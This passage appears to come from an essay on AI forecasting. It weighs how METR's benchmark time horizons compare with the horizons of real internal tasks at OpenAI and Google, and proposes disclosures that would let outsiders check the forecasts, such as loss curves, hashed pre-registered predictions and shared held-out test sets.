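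Naam puts the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. Using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the capabilities index, he estimates that METR's benchmark would imply roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer. The forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

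Richard Hanania sides with Naam in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, where he answers a critic called Mouthy Infidel. The critic had pointed to rapid exponential growth on METR's time horizons, the capabilities index and RE-Bench (a test of AI research engineering), and argued that extending those trends implies very short timelines. The critic's argument is a fair summary of the case for trend forecasts, but Naam's data cast doubt on whether benchmark gains carry over to the workplace, and more benchmarks of the same kind can't settle that.

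A better defence is that forecasters expected a gap. As Naam acknowledges, METR knew that a field expert could be as much as ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times it used to set task lengths, and the AI 2027 team had also allowed for a large difference. If OpenAI and Google measured length by how long their own experts would take, that accounts for a factor of ten and leaves a gap of about three- to fourfold. With horizons doubling every four months, that is seven or eight months of progress. Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months.

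The rate of growth therefore matters more than the gap. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and forecasts based on benchmarks will become less accurate. But the trend predicts only one doubling in those four months, and researchers may give models harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

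An AI that often fails can still speed up research considerably. Suppose a researcher gives an AI a four-hour task, the AI succeeds half the time, and checking the result takes half an hour. If the researcher does the task by hand after each failure, it takes 2.5 hours on average, which is 1.6 times as fast as working without AI. The same AI would fail a four-hour test that required 80% success. Naam's figures are therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research. They are a much stronger objection to reading a 40-hour benchmark horizon as meaning that AI can do a week's work unattended.

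Using benchmark tasks instead of real ones can change a forecast for one year ahead by a factor of more than 30, while switching between the slow and fast doubling times changes it by a factor of about three.

### The disclosures that would help most

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis of OpenAI's losses also discusses what further data would help interpret them. The worked forecast above would benefit most from a plot of loss against compute that included the small runs. Outsiders could then estimate the exponent and the irreducible loss for that developer's methods and text. If the irreducible loss turned out to be 0.5, the forecast range would narrow from 0.50–0.71 to 0.61–0.67, and the remaining uncertainty would come from future efficiency gains.

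Such a plot would harm the developer more than a list of losses does, because rivals could see how efficiently it trains and roughly how much it spends. A relative scale, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, would hide less than it did in 2023, since anyone with a decent estimate of one model's compute could convert the other values to actual compute. Releasing results from the small runs behind a model two generations old would do much less harm. The methods would be out of date, but the data would still show how accurately a frontier developer can extrapolate.

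If a developer registered its predictions before each training run, outsiders could learn its typical forecast error. The developer could keep each prediction secret until the run ended. It would combine the predicted loss with a long random string and publish a cryptographic hash of the two, a short code that anyone can later check but nobody can work backwards from. Without the random string, a rival could find the prediction by trying every plausible loss. When the run ended, the developer would release the prediction and the string. It would also have to promise in advance to reveal every prediction, because otherwise it could reveal only the good ones. The main drawbacks are embarrassment after a miss and, for a listed company, the legal risk of making a forecast that investors might rely on.

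A shared held-out set would make losses comparable between companies. Running the test takes little compute, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble the text. Keeping the text secret is harder. If the developer runs the test, the text could end up in its training data. If the third party runs it, the developer has to give an outsider access to an unreleased base model, which is a security risk. Using new text for each round and retesting older models on it would reduce the risk that models have trained on the test text. The developer would also no longer be able to choose text on which its own models look good.

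Reinforcement-learning curves are probably the most sensitive of these disclosures. A full set would show which tasks a developer trains on, how much compute it uses on them and where its methods stop working, all of which a rival could use. A developer could hide most of this by averaging scores over many tasks and giving compute as a share of what it used for pretraining. Forecasters would still learn whether scores were levelling off and how much further reinforcement learning could grow before it took up most of the training compute.

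Forecasters could not use any of this to judge how well a model does real work. For that they need monthly success rates on internal tasks, broken down by task length and measured the same way each time, as OpenAI has begun to publish. The drawback is mainly commercial, because a company that reports 80% reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes may put off customers. OpenAI and Google have both accepted that risk, and Naam argues that Anthropic should too.
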